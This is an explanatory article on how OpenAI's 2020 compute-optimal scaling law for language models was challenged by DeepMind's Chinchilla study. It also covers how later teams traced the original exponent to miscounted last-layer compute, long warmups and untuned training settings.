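# How rival labs and outside replicators corrected published AI scaling laws

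## What a compute-optimal scaling law is, and what OpenAI's 2020 version told labs to do

A scaling law for language models is a curve fitted to many training runs that predicts how well a model will perform from its size, the amount of text it trains on, or the computation used to train it. Labs need these curves because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they must choose its size and the amount of text beforehand. They train many small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of these fits, reports that developers rely heavily on them for crucial training decisions, and that the equation, training setup and optimization method chosen may each change the conclusion.

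A compute-optimal scaling law describes how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text to get the lowest prediction error. OpenAI published an influential one in January 2020. Google's DeepMind published a different one in March 2022, named after its Chinchilla model. Outside researchers later found errors in part of DeepMind's fit. The dispute is about a few quantities, mainly one exponent.

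### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model of this kind predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and OpenAI's 2020 dataset had about 1.4 tokens per word. The model's size, N, is its number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens the model trains on.

One example is GPT-3 Small, the smallest of the eight models that OpenAI trained for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It has 125 million parameters in 12 layers, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, or 2,400 tokens per parameter.

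The compute budget C is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. To process one token the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, another 4N. Hence

C ≈ 6ND

which for GPT-3 Small comes to 6 × 125 million × 300 billion, or about 2.25 × 10^20 FLOP. OpenAI's papers often use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, equal to 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP; the same run took about 2.6 of them. The formula leaves out a cost that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. For GPT-3 Small that would add up to about a fifth, for the full-size GPT-3 little more than one percent.

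Loss measures a model's prediction error. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the reported loss is the average over many tokens. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in OpenAI's vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a very large model's loss fell from 3.15 after one billion tokens to 2.31 after 12 billion and 1.85 after 270 billion. The geometric average of the probability it gave to the right token therefore rose from about 4 percent to about 16 percent.

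Some training settings matter later, because they turned out to affect the answer.

- The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes between one adjustment of its parameters and the next. Each adjustment is a step, so D is batch size times steps; GPT-3 Small, with batches of half a million tokens, took about 600,000.
- The learning rate sets how large each adjustment is, and the learning-rate schedule is the plan by which it changes during a run. Typically it falls along a cosine curve towards the end.
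- Warmup is the opening stretch of the schedule, in which the learning rate climbs from near zero so that early adjustments do not destabilize the model.
- Embedding parameters form the table that turns each token, and its position, into a list of numbers the model can work on. They make up about 40 million of GPT-3 Small's 125 million parameters but under half a percent of the full-size GPT-3, so leaving them out of N changes small models a great deal and large ones hardly at all.

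### Deriving the optimal split

The formula now in common use comes from the Chinchilla paper, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens (B here is not batch size). All five constants, E, A, B, α and β, come from fitting the formula to the results of training runs.

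Now fix the budget. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing N also chooses D = C/(6N), and the formula becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B·(6N/C)^β

As N rises the second term falls and the third one climbs, so there is a lowest point between a model too small for its budget and one that sees too little text. At that point the derivative with respect to N is zero. Taking it and multiplying through by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

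which means that one percent more parameters would lower the loss by exactly as much as one percent more tokens. Substitute D = C/(6N) once more and solve:

N = G·(C/6)^a, with a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(1−a)

So the best model size grows as C to the power a, the size exponent, and the best amount of data grows as C to the power 1−a. The exponent a depends only on α and β. A and B affect only the coefficient G, and E affects neither a nor G. If α and β are equal, a is one half, and parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. If β is larger, the data penalty shrinks faster as D grows, so lack of parameters becomes the bottleneck and more of any added compute should go into model size. For a to reach 0.73, β would have to be 2.7 times α.

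### The Kaplan rule

OpenAI estimated that the best model size for a given amount of compute grows as compute to the power 0.73. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings, on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI's web page for the paper is dated January 23, 2020.

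The formula above did not yet exist when Kaplan and colleagues made their estimate. They recorded the loss throughout each run, so each run gave a loss for every compute budget up to its own total. For each budget, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted a power law to those sizes. The size exponent taken directly from the runs was 0.88. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues take this figure from one of the 2020 paper's graphs.

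Kaplan and colleagues did not recommend 0.88, because nearly all their runs had used the same batch size, 524,288 tokens. Earlier work at OpenAI had found a critical batch size, above which larger batches waste compute, and had found that it rises as the loss falls. They therefore converted each run's compute C into an estimate of what it would have cost with very small batches:

C_min = C / (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

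With their fitted constants, a model at a loss of 4 has a critical batch size of about 270,000 tokens, and the correction cuts its compute to roughly a third. At a loss of 2.5, the critical batch size is about 2.5 million tokens, and the correction cuts compute only to five sixths. Because the correction lowers compute proportionally much more for small, high-loss models, the same range of model sizes spans a wider range of compute, and the slope drops from 0.88 to 0.73.

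They also checked the result theoretically, using a loss formula with one term for model size and one for the number of training steps. They described the agreement as close, though their rounded exponents give 0.68 by this method. Substituting their separate exponents for model size (0.076) and dataset size (0.095) for α and β gives a = 0.56, but the substitution is invalid. The data exponent came from runs on small fixed datasets, which could be repeated until the model stopped improving, whereas D in the formula above counts the tokens processed in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, does not address this difference when it derives the preference for large models from the larger data exponent.

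Under the Kaplan rule, a lab with ten times the compute should use about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' later summary. Kaplan and colleagues rounded these figures to five and two, and the exponents give 5.4 and 1.9. The unadjusted exponent of 0.88 would have given 7.6 times the parameters and only 1.3 times the tokens.

The 2020 paper also advised labs to stop training early. It was then common to train a model until its loss had nearly stopped falling. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times larger, stopped when its loss was still about 10 percent above its floor, would reach the same loss with 65 percent less compute. This advice has held up, since Hoffmann and colleagues also concluded that large models should stop short of their lowest possible loss, though they disagreed about how far short. The 2020 paper summed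 up its findings in a sentence that reads as advice: "Big models may be more important than big data."

In "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they had no theory from which the laws followed and that they might have failed to tune some setting with an important effect on scaling. They also said they had not tried higher learning rates for the short runs, which a compute-optimal rule depends on.

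### The models that followed

OpenAI acted on the analysis within months. Brown and colleagues write that it led them to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was typical. Their example is a GPT-3 model of about 3 billion parameters that used roughly the same compute as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model almost ten times smaller. The full GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's Gopher, which went further in the same direction, as did Megatron-Turing NLG after it.

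| Model | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND, in FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (2022) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |

Chinchilla's optimum, for comparison, is about 20 tokens per parameter.

The evidence that the Kaplan rule caused these choices is clearest for GPT-3, because OpenAI's own staff say it did. For the later models, the evidence comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who describe the habit of training on about 300 billion tokens as following the Kaplan analysis and GPT-3's setup. Several of them had worked on Gopher, so their account of that model is close to first-hand.

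None of the three applied the rule exactly. For GPT-3's compute budget, the coefficients that Kaplan and colleagues tabulated give a model of about 310 billion parameters trained on 150 billion tokens at the critical batch size, so OpenAI built a smaller model than its own formula recommended. But from GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, model size grew faster than the rule prescribed. Compute grew 2.7-fold, which under the rule meant 2.1 times the parameters and 1.3 times the tokens; the actual figures were 3 times and 0.9 times. Labs seem to have taken a general preference for larger models from the paper and adopted GPT-3's token count as a convention.

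The 2020 paper also estimated where its laws must fail. Its rule increases data so slowly that, at some compute budget, the predicted loss is lower than the paper's law for limited data allows. The paper put this point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and called it "many orders of magnitude away". Two years later, Megatron-Turing NLG used about 9,900 petaflop/s-days, by the 6ND estimate.

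### Why the exponent matters more than the coefficient

A wrong coefficient throws off the recommended model size by the same factor at every compute budget. If G is twice what it should be, every model comes out twice the best size, and a test at a scale the lab can easily run will reveal the error. The penalty is also mild. On the 2020 fits, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most about 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

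A scaling law with the wrong exponent can match every small run and still be far off at the larger budget it was meant for. If two laws agree at some budget, but one has a model-size exponent of 0.73 and the other 0.50, their recommended sizes differ by a factor of 1.7 at ten times that budget and 4.9 at a thousand times. The gap in tokens per parameter is the square of the gap in size, because a larger model trains on proportionally fewer tokens at the same budget. At a thousand times the budget, tokens per parameter therefore differ by a factor of 24.

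Porian and colleagues found the same spread in measured training runs. They first approximated OpenAI's original setup on one web dataset, with compute budgets spanning a factor of about 2,000. The exponent was 0.835, and the best number of tokens per parameter fell from 1,536 at the smallest budget to 8 at the largest. After they changed how they counted compute and tuned the training settings, the exponent was 0.497 and the ratio stayed between 14 and 16.

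OpenAI extrapolated far enough for this to matter. The largest model in the 2020 study would have used about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP if run for the full standard schedule of 131 billion tokens. GPT-3's budget was some 270 times greater. Two laws with exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 that agreed exactly at the edge of the 2020 data would differ at GPT-3's budget by a factor of 3.6 in model size and 13 in tokens per parameter. At Megatron-Turing NLG's budget, the factors are 4.6 and 21.

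## Testing a rule with new training runs: DeepMind's Chinchilla study

DeepMind used more than 400 new training runs to answer OpenAI's question of how to divide a compute budget. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models ranging from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most of the models in their analysis had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. Unlike OpenAI, they also counted embedding parameters in N.

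Kaplan and colleagues had measured losses partway through runs that nearly all followed one long learning-rate schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues' main design change was to train each model size for several different lengths and match the schedule to each, so that the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak over roughly the length of the run. In their tests, a schedule more than 25 percent longer than the run made the final loss noticeably worse.

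### Three estimates of the size exponent

In Approach 1, the team trained four models at each of a fixed set of sizes, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters, with schedule lengths that spanned a factor of 16. They smoothed each run's loss curve and interpolated between its points to get a loss for every amount of compute up to the run's total. At each of 1,500 compute values, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its size and the tokens it had processed so far. They fitted a power law to those sizes as a function of compute and got an exponent of 0.50. The method is close to OpenAI's, except that it uses four schedules for each size. Every lowest-loss point fell in the last 15 percent of its run, which suggests that a model does best when its schedule ends about where training stops.

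In Approach 2, the team fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For each budget they trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, and set the number of tokens so that every run used exactly that budget. Plotting final loss against model size gives a valley-shaped IsoFLOP curve. The team fitted a parabola to each curve and took its lowest point as the best size. They then fitted a power law relating best size to compute across the nine budgets, and got an exponent of 0.49. This approach has fewer data points than Approach 1, but each one comes from a finished run. The team repeated it with four budgets on each of two other datasets, and got exponents of 0.50 on C4, a collection of web pages, and 0.53 on code from GitHub.

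Approach 3 fits the formula L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses of all the runs at once. The team searched for the five constants that bring the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the measured loss. They measured closeness with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs cannot dominate the fit. They set the boundary between small and large errors at 0.001, or about 0.1 percent of the loss. Because the optimizer can get stuck in a poor solution, they started it from a grid of 4,500 points and kept the best result. They published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with a size exponent of 0.46. Outside researchers later found this fit to be faulty.

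To estimate uncertainty, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the fits on 100 random samples, each containing 80 percent of the data. The middle 80 percent of the exponents ran from 0.488 to 0.502 for Approach 1, from 0.462 to 0.534 for Approach 2 and from 0.454 to 0.455 for Approach 3. All three ranges are well below OpenAI's 0.73. However, they reflect only how much the exponent depends on which runs are in the sample, so a mistake common to all the runs would not widen them.

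For the compute used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues projected a best size of 67 billion parameters by Approach 1, 63 billion by Approach 2 and 40 billion by Approach 3. They attributed Approach 3's lower figure to a slight curve in the data. The best size seemed to grow more slowly at large budgets than it would under a power law, and Approach 3 gave more weight to the runs with the most compute. When they split the Approach 1 results into thirds by compute and fitted each third separately, the slopes differed. They left the curvature out of their rule and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

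With an exponent of one half, ten times the compute means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Under Approach 1, a model the size of GPT-3 should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times what OpenAI used. The 3.7 trillion figure comes from the preprint's table of projections, but the main text gives 4.2 trillion for the same model.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The team began with a small test at 10^21 FLOP. The best model size for that budget was 4.68 billion parameters by OpenAI's formula and 2.86 billion by Approach 1. The team trained one model of 4.74 billion parameters and another of 2.80 billion, with the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width. By the 6ND formula, the larger model trained on about 35 billion tokens and the smaller one on about 60 billion, and the smaller one performed better by the end of training.

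For the large test they used DeepMind's own flagship model, Gopher. DeepMind had trained it in line with the Kaplan rule's emphasis on size, so the lab was correcting its own practice as well as a rival's paper. Four of the six people credited in the Gopher paper with designing the model and its training, including Hoffmann and Borgeaud, also co-wrote the Chinchilla paper. The Gopher project could not have exposed the problem by itself. Rae and colleagues trained all six of their models, from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens, so they had no runs that showed the effect of more data.

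DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter compared with Gopher's 1.1. It chose the size from the upper end of the 40 to 70 billion range that the three approaches suggested. Both models have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide. The two models used close to equal compute. The rounded figures give 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists slightly different token counts, 1.34 trillion for Chinchilla and 325 billion for Gopher, which bring the compute totals within about 3 percent.

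| Benchmark (percent correct) | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 67.6 | 60.0 |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 65.1 | 54.4 |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 82.3 | 71.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall, 64 examples given) | 35.5 | 28.2 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 77.4 | 74.5 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 81.8 | 81.8 |

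Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and lost in four. It lost on only four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. Its MMLU score was above the 63.4 percent that a group of forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, more than a year after the study. Chinchilla also scored higher than Megatron-Turing NLG on LAMBADA and on three of the four common-sense tests for which both have results. Megatron-Turing NLG is much larger and was trained with about one and a half times the compute.

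Chinchilla also predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of test texts. Hoffmann and colleagues gave this result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test passages.

Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than model size and data. DeepMind trained it with a newer optimizer, AdamW in place of Adam, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, changed the tokenizer slightly, and adjusted the mix of training text. When the team tried the new optimizer and the extra precision on a 680-million-parameter model, the new setup clearly beat the old one. Some of Chinchilla's lead must therefore come from better training methods, but the paper has no estimate of how much at full scale. The test at 10^21 FLOP is a fairer comparison in this respect because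 its two models shared their settings, but one was only 1.7 times the size of the other.

### Why the comparison settled more than a second curve

If DeepMind had published only its exponents, readers would have had two conflicting curves that each fit its own team's training runs. The teams had used different text, schedules, ranges of model size and ways of counting parameters, and any of these might have explained the disagreement. Readers would also have had to extrapolate a long way from either curve to reach the models that labs wanted to build. The largest compute budget in Approach 2 was about 190 times smaller than Gopher's.

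A compute-optimal rule is advice about which model to train. DeepMind tested its rule by training the model it favored, Chinchilla, on Gopher's compute budget and comparing it with Gopher, which followed the competing approach. This comparison avoids the extrapolation, and readers can accept it without accepting a formula or agreeing on whether to count embeddings. DeepMind also made its prediction before the run, so it could not adjust the curve to suit the result.

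Gopher was smaller than the Kaplan rule required. Scaling OpenAI's 4.68 billion parameters up to Gopher's budget with an exponent of 0.73 gives a model of about 480 billion. Nobody trained that model, but Chinchilla's result still counts against the rule because loss has a single minimum along each IsoFLOP curve. If a 280-billion-parameter model does worse than a 70-billion one at the same compute, the minimum is below 280 billion, and a 480-billion model would do even worse.

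By the same reasoning, Chinchilla would have beaten Gopher whether the bottom was at 40 billion, 67 billion or 100 billion parameters. So the result does not measure the exponent, and it could not have revealed an error in Approach 3. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable large-scale runs, one of each model, and none in between. DeepMind did not release Chinchilla, so outsiders could check only the published results.

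### DeepMind's explanation for the disagreement

Hoffmann and colleagues thought OpenAI's learning-rate schedule was an important reason for its different answer. The schedule lowered the learning rate over about 130 billion tokens, so a loss measured after, say, 10 billion tokens came from a model whose learning rate had barely begun to fall. A run planned to end at 10 billion tokens would have reached a lower loss. OpenAI's measurements would therefore have made short training look worse than it is, which in DeepMind's view contributed to OpenAI's conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. The DeepMind team also pointed to OpenAI's use of smaller models. DeepMind's own results showed curvature, so fits to small models gave different slopes from fits to large ones.

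This explanation was a hypothesis. The experiments with overlong schedules showed that a mismatch raises the loss but, as Porian and colleagues point out, not that it changes the exponent. When that team tested the idea, they found that the schedule accounted for little of the gap. DeepMind had changed too many things at once to isolate a cause, and Li and colleagues make the same complaint about the later studies that revisited OpenAI's result. But a lab could adopt the Chinchilla rule without knowing why the Kaplan rule had failed, because the comparison with Gopher did not depend on the explanation.

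### Fits by other labs

Google, DeepSeek and Meta each reached a similar rule with their own models. Google's PaLM 2 team reported in 2023 that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. This is the least independent of the three checks on DeepMind, since Google and DeepMind have the same parent company.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tested eight compute budgets between 10^17 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP, with ten combinations of model size and data at each. Later versions of the 2023 survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* report exponents of 0.524 for model size and 0.476 for data. These are not exactly comparable with Chinchilla's because DeepSeek measured model size by the compute used per token, excluding embeddings. That measure includes the compute needed to read long texts, which a parameter count misses.

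Meta used Approach 2 for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes test runs with budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters. The exponent it reports, 0.53, is for tokens; the matching exponent for model size is 0.47. Meta extrapolated to a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times its largest test budget. This gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built one with 405 billion parameters. The published constants, an exponent of 0.53 and a coefficient of 0.29, don't reproduce that token count. They give 10.5 trillion, and even the highest values that round to them give only about 14 trillion.

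*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), which compares standard language models with an alternative architecture, reports exponents further from one half, at 0.575 for model size and 0.424 for data. The last column of the table below shows how each pair of exponents would change the best number of tokens per parameter if compute grew a thousandfold.

| Fit | Size exponent | Data exponent | Tokens per parameter after 1,000 times the compute |
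|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | × 0.04 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, Approach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | unchanged |
| Approach 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | × 1.1 |
| Approach 3, as published | 0.46 | 0.54 | × 1.7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.524 | 0.476 | × 0.7 |
| Meta | 0.47 | 0.53 | × 1.5 |
| Porian and colleagues, after corrections | 0.497 | 0.503 | unchanged |
| *xLSTM Scaling Laws* | 0.575 | 0.424 | × 0.35 |

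All of these fits gave exponents closer to Chinchilla's than to OpenAI's. Since the groups used their own text, code and hardware, this is good evidence against 0.73, but it is weaker evidence for exactly 0.50. Meta and Porian's team both estimated the best model size from curves at fixed compute, as Approach 2 does. Later researchers found a bias in that method, which could affect several of these results together. None of the groups repeated the Gopher test by training a second large model of the size that the Kaplan rule prescribes.

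Estimates of the number of tokens per parameter vary more. Meta's prediction implies about 41, twice Chinchilla's figure. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12, with no clear trend as compute grows.

One possible reason is the training text. DeepSeek found that data quality shifts the optimum, and *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) says that models trained on better data need fewer tokens per parameter. If so, a lab that improves its dataset would have to refit the law before relying on it. But the evidence is mixed. In the 2025 experiments that found a ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, different methods of selecting the training text led to similar ratios, within the margin of error. DeepMind's exponents for web pages and computer code differed by only 0.03.

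*Predictable Scale* (2025) rejects a constant ratio of tokens to parameters altogether. It proposes a different formula, called Farseer, under which the best ratio keeps rising with compute. As support, it cites the large amounts of text used to train recent Llama and Qwen models. But a smaller model costs less to run, so a developer may deliberately train it well past the compute-optimal point, and its token count is then weak evidence of where that point lies.

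## Finding the cause: how later teams reproduced OpenAI's answer and removed its errors

The Chinchilla study gave labs a better rule but did not establish why OpenAI's runs had led to a worse one. Two teams, working independently, published explanations in June 2024. Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's wrong exponent by training models under its conditions, then corrected those conditions one at a time until they got DeepMind's exponent. Pearce and Song did almost no training for *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). They assumed DeepMind's loss formula was correct and calculated what OpenAI would have measured.

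Both teams faulted how OpenAI counted parameters and compute. Porian's team also faulted its warmup and training settings. OpenAI had described all of these choices in its paper, though in July 2026 Diogo Almeida, a former OpenAI researcher, gave an account of a "bug".

### Reproducing the wrong exponent

Porian's team trained 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs on two public datasets. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens and resembles OpenAI's Reddit-based collection. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens of general web pages and resembles the largest part of DeepMind's training text.

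They copied the settings they suspected: OpenAI's batch size, its warmup of 3,000 steps, its slow learning-rate decay, and its way of counting N. Other parts of their setup differed from OpenAI's. Their models followed the newer Llama design and were trained on passages twice as long, using the AdamW optimizer.

They estimated the best model size from IsoFLOP curves at 12 compute budgets, each double the last, from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. To estimate the uncertainty, they added random noise to the losses, about as large as the variation between repeated runs, and refitted many times.

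The reproduced exponent was 0.835 on RefinedWeb and 0.864 on OpenWebText2. Both are close to OpenAI's unadjusted 0.88, which is the right comparison because this first experiment did not include OpenAI's correction for batch size. The match is not exact, since the 95 percent interval on RefinedWeb, 0.82 to 0.85, excludes 0.88. The models differed from OpenAI's in many other ways, so the copied settings are probably enough to produce most of the error.

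The table shows the results after each change the team made to the settings. Each row keeps the changes above it, except that the last row drops the learning-rate decay.

| Experiment | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's conditions reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
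| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size, learning rate and AdamW's β2 tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

### Counting the last layer

A language model's last layer does the reverse of its embedding table, turning the model's final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI's models used one table for both, so when Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of the parameter count N, they left out the last layer too. They excluded embeddings because models of different depths then fell on a single curve of loss against size.

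That curve describes models trained with no limit on compute. When compute is limited, it matters that the two uses of the table need very different amounts of it. Looking up a token takes almost none, while the last layer multiplies by the whole table for every token the model processes. OpenAI listed the last layer's compute in its table of operations but left it out of the total.

The last layer has as many parameters as the model's width times its vocabulary. In the smallest of Porian's models that is 96 × 50,432, or 4.8 million of the model's 5.2 million parameters. In the largest, the last layer holds only 8 percent of the parameters. OpenAI's count therefore understates the compute needed to train the smallest model by a factor of about 16, but barely changes the figure for the largest. At the lowest compute budget, it would let the smallest model train on 6.3 billion tokens, when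 the budget is enough for only 0.4 billion.

Leaving out the last layer's compute makes small models look better than they are at small budgets. It has little effect on large models, so the best model size appears to grow faster with compute than it does. When Porian's team counted the last layer, the exponent for this growth on RefinedWeb fell from 0.835 to 0.706.

### Shortening the warmup

OpenAI warmed up the learning rate over 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, regardless of model size. That is a small part of a long run, but the smallest of Porian's models needs only about 103 million tokens in total at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. Under OpenAI's schedule, it would finish training with its learning rate at less than 7 percent of the intended peak.

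A small model stopped during the learning-rate warmup has a much higher loss than it could have reached. If it trains for longer, its learning rate keeps climbing and its loss falls quickly, so the extra tokens look unusually valuable. At small budgets, the best choice therefore appears to be a very small model trained long enough to finish the warmup. Beyond that budget, the number of tokens needs to grow only slowly, and most of the added compute goes into model size.

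In the reproduced results, the ratios in the table's first row imply that the best run used about 1.8 billion tokens at the smallest budget, just past the end of the warmup, and about 5.8 billion at the largest. Data therefore grew only about threefold while compute grew 2,000-fold. OpenAI's 2020 paper contained the same warning sign. Porian and colleagues point out that in one of its graphs, the best number of steps is close to or below 3,000 for many budgets.

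They fixed this by making the warmup last as many tokens as the model has parameters, which lowered the exponent from 0.706 to 0.602. The exact length doesn't seem to matter much. In a test on a model with 108 million parameters, warmups from a quarter of that length to eight times that length gave losses between 3.53 and 3.55. At 16 times that length, the loss rose to 3.59. That warmup took up 1.7 billion of the run's 2.1 billion tokens and was about as long as OpenAI's.

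### Matching the decay and tuning the optimizer

The next experiment tested DeepMind's suspicion about the learning-rate schedule. In the range Porian's team studied, the best runs used at most 10 billion tokens, by which point OpenAI's schedule would have lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent. OpenAI's compute-limited measurements therefore came from models whose learning rate had barely decayed. Porian's team trained a separate set of models for each compute budget, with a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to 1 percent of its peak exactly when the budget ran out. This lowered the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571.

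Most of the remaining gap came from training settings that suited large models but not small ones. With OpenAI's batch size, the 5-million-parameter model gets only about 200 steps from its 103 million training tokens, too few to train it well. To find better settings, the team made 642 short runs on models of up to 221 million parameters and fitted trends for the best batch size and learning rate. The batches they chose range from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model, which gives it about 2,500 steps, to 1.3 million tokens for the largest.

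Smaller batches also required a change to the optimizer, AdamW. Gradients indicate how to change each parameter, and AdamW scales each change using a running average of recent squared gradients. The setting β2 controls the length of that average, which is roughly 20 steps at 0.95 and roughly 100 at 0.99. Gradients from small batches are noisier and need the longer average. When the team left β2 at 0.95, its trend for the best batch size did not hold among the small models.

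With these settings and a constant learning rate, the exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.497. The table understates the effect of tuning because its second-to-last row includes learning-rate decay. The shortened-warmup experiment is a fairer comparison because it also had practically no decay. Relative to that experiment, tuning lowered the exponent from 0.602 to 0.497, about as much as shortening the warmup did.

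Porian and colleagues chose their settings using runs of exactly 20 tokens per parameter, DeepMind's recommended ratio, and they acknowledge that this might favor DeepMind's answer. To check, they used losses recorded partway through the tuning runs to estimate the result with the best settings for every combination of model size and data. The exponent changed by less than 0.032 and moved away from OpenAI's value. The estimate comes from small models and not from a new set of runs, but the possible bias is far too small to explain the gap between OpenAI's and DeepMind's answers.

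### Putting the errors back

The team also kept the tuned settings but restored the long warmup and again left the last layer out of the count. The exponent rose to 0.717, close to the 0.73 that OpenAI published.

The reverse test identifies the errors in the Kaplan rule more precisely than the sequence of corrections does. It suggests that OpenAI's adjustment for batch size, which lowered the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73, worked about as well as real tuning would have. So the published rule was wrong mainly because of the last layer and the warmup, which the adjustment did not correct. According to Porian's team, a later OpenAI study of images, video and other data had the same two problems. That study used tuned settings for its small models and also got an exponent near 0.73.

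All these errors hurt small models most, so the effect of removing one may depend on which others remain. The reverse test also showed that the counting and warmup errors together had nearly the same effect on tuned and untuned models. Removing both from the untuned models lowered the exponent by 0.233, and restoring both to the tuned models raised it by 0.220. The effect of each error alone is less certain, because the team did not restore them separately.

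Several of the errors were hard to see in a plot of loss against compute. Long warmups and large batches made small models' losses too high, while leaving the last layer out of the count made their compute too low. These two distortions nearly cancelled, so the curves of best loss from the first and last experiments in the table almost coincide. A smooth curve that fit OpenAI's data would not have shown that the split between model size and data was wrong.

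Extrapolation was a better test of whether the settings were well chosen. For each experiment, Porian's team fitted a curve to the best losses at small budgets and checked it against the losses at larger ones. Only the curve from the tuned models predicted those larger-budget losses well. The team then trained a 901-million-parameter model on about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, three times their largest earlier budget, and its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend. They suggest that a predictable trend in the best loss is a sign of well-chosen settings.

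All the experiments together took 3.03 × 10^21 FLOP, about half a percent of Chinchilla's training compute. A university group with access to a supercomputer could make the diagnosis because each error is largest in small models. But the exponent comes from compute budgets more than 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's, and the study could not check whether other problems appear at Chinchilla's scale.

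### Recovering the error from Chinchilla's formula

Pearce and Song, of Microsoft Research and MIT, asked whether OpenAI's exponent could arise even if DeepMind's law were correct. They found how total parameters relate to non-embedding parameters and put that relation into DeepMind's formula. They then derived the best non-embedding size for each amount of non-embedding compute and fitted a power law over OpenAI's range of model sizes.

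The relation comes from the shape of the models. If depth and width grow together, the parameters in the main layers grow as the cube of the width, while the embedding table grows only in proportion to the width. Embeddings therefore grow as the cube root of the rest. Fitted to DeepMind's list of model designs, this gives

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

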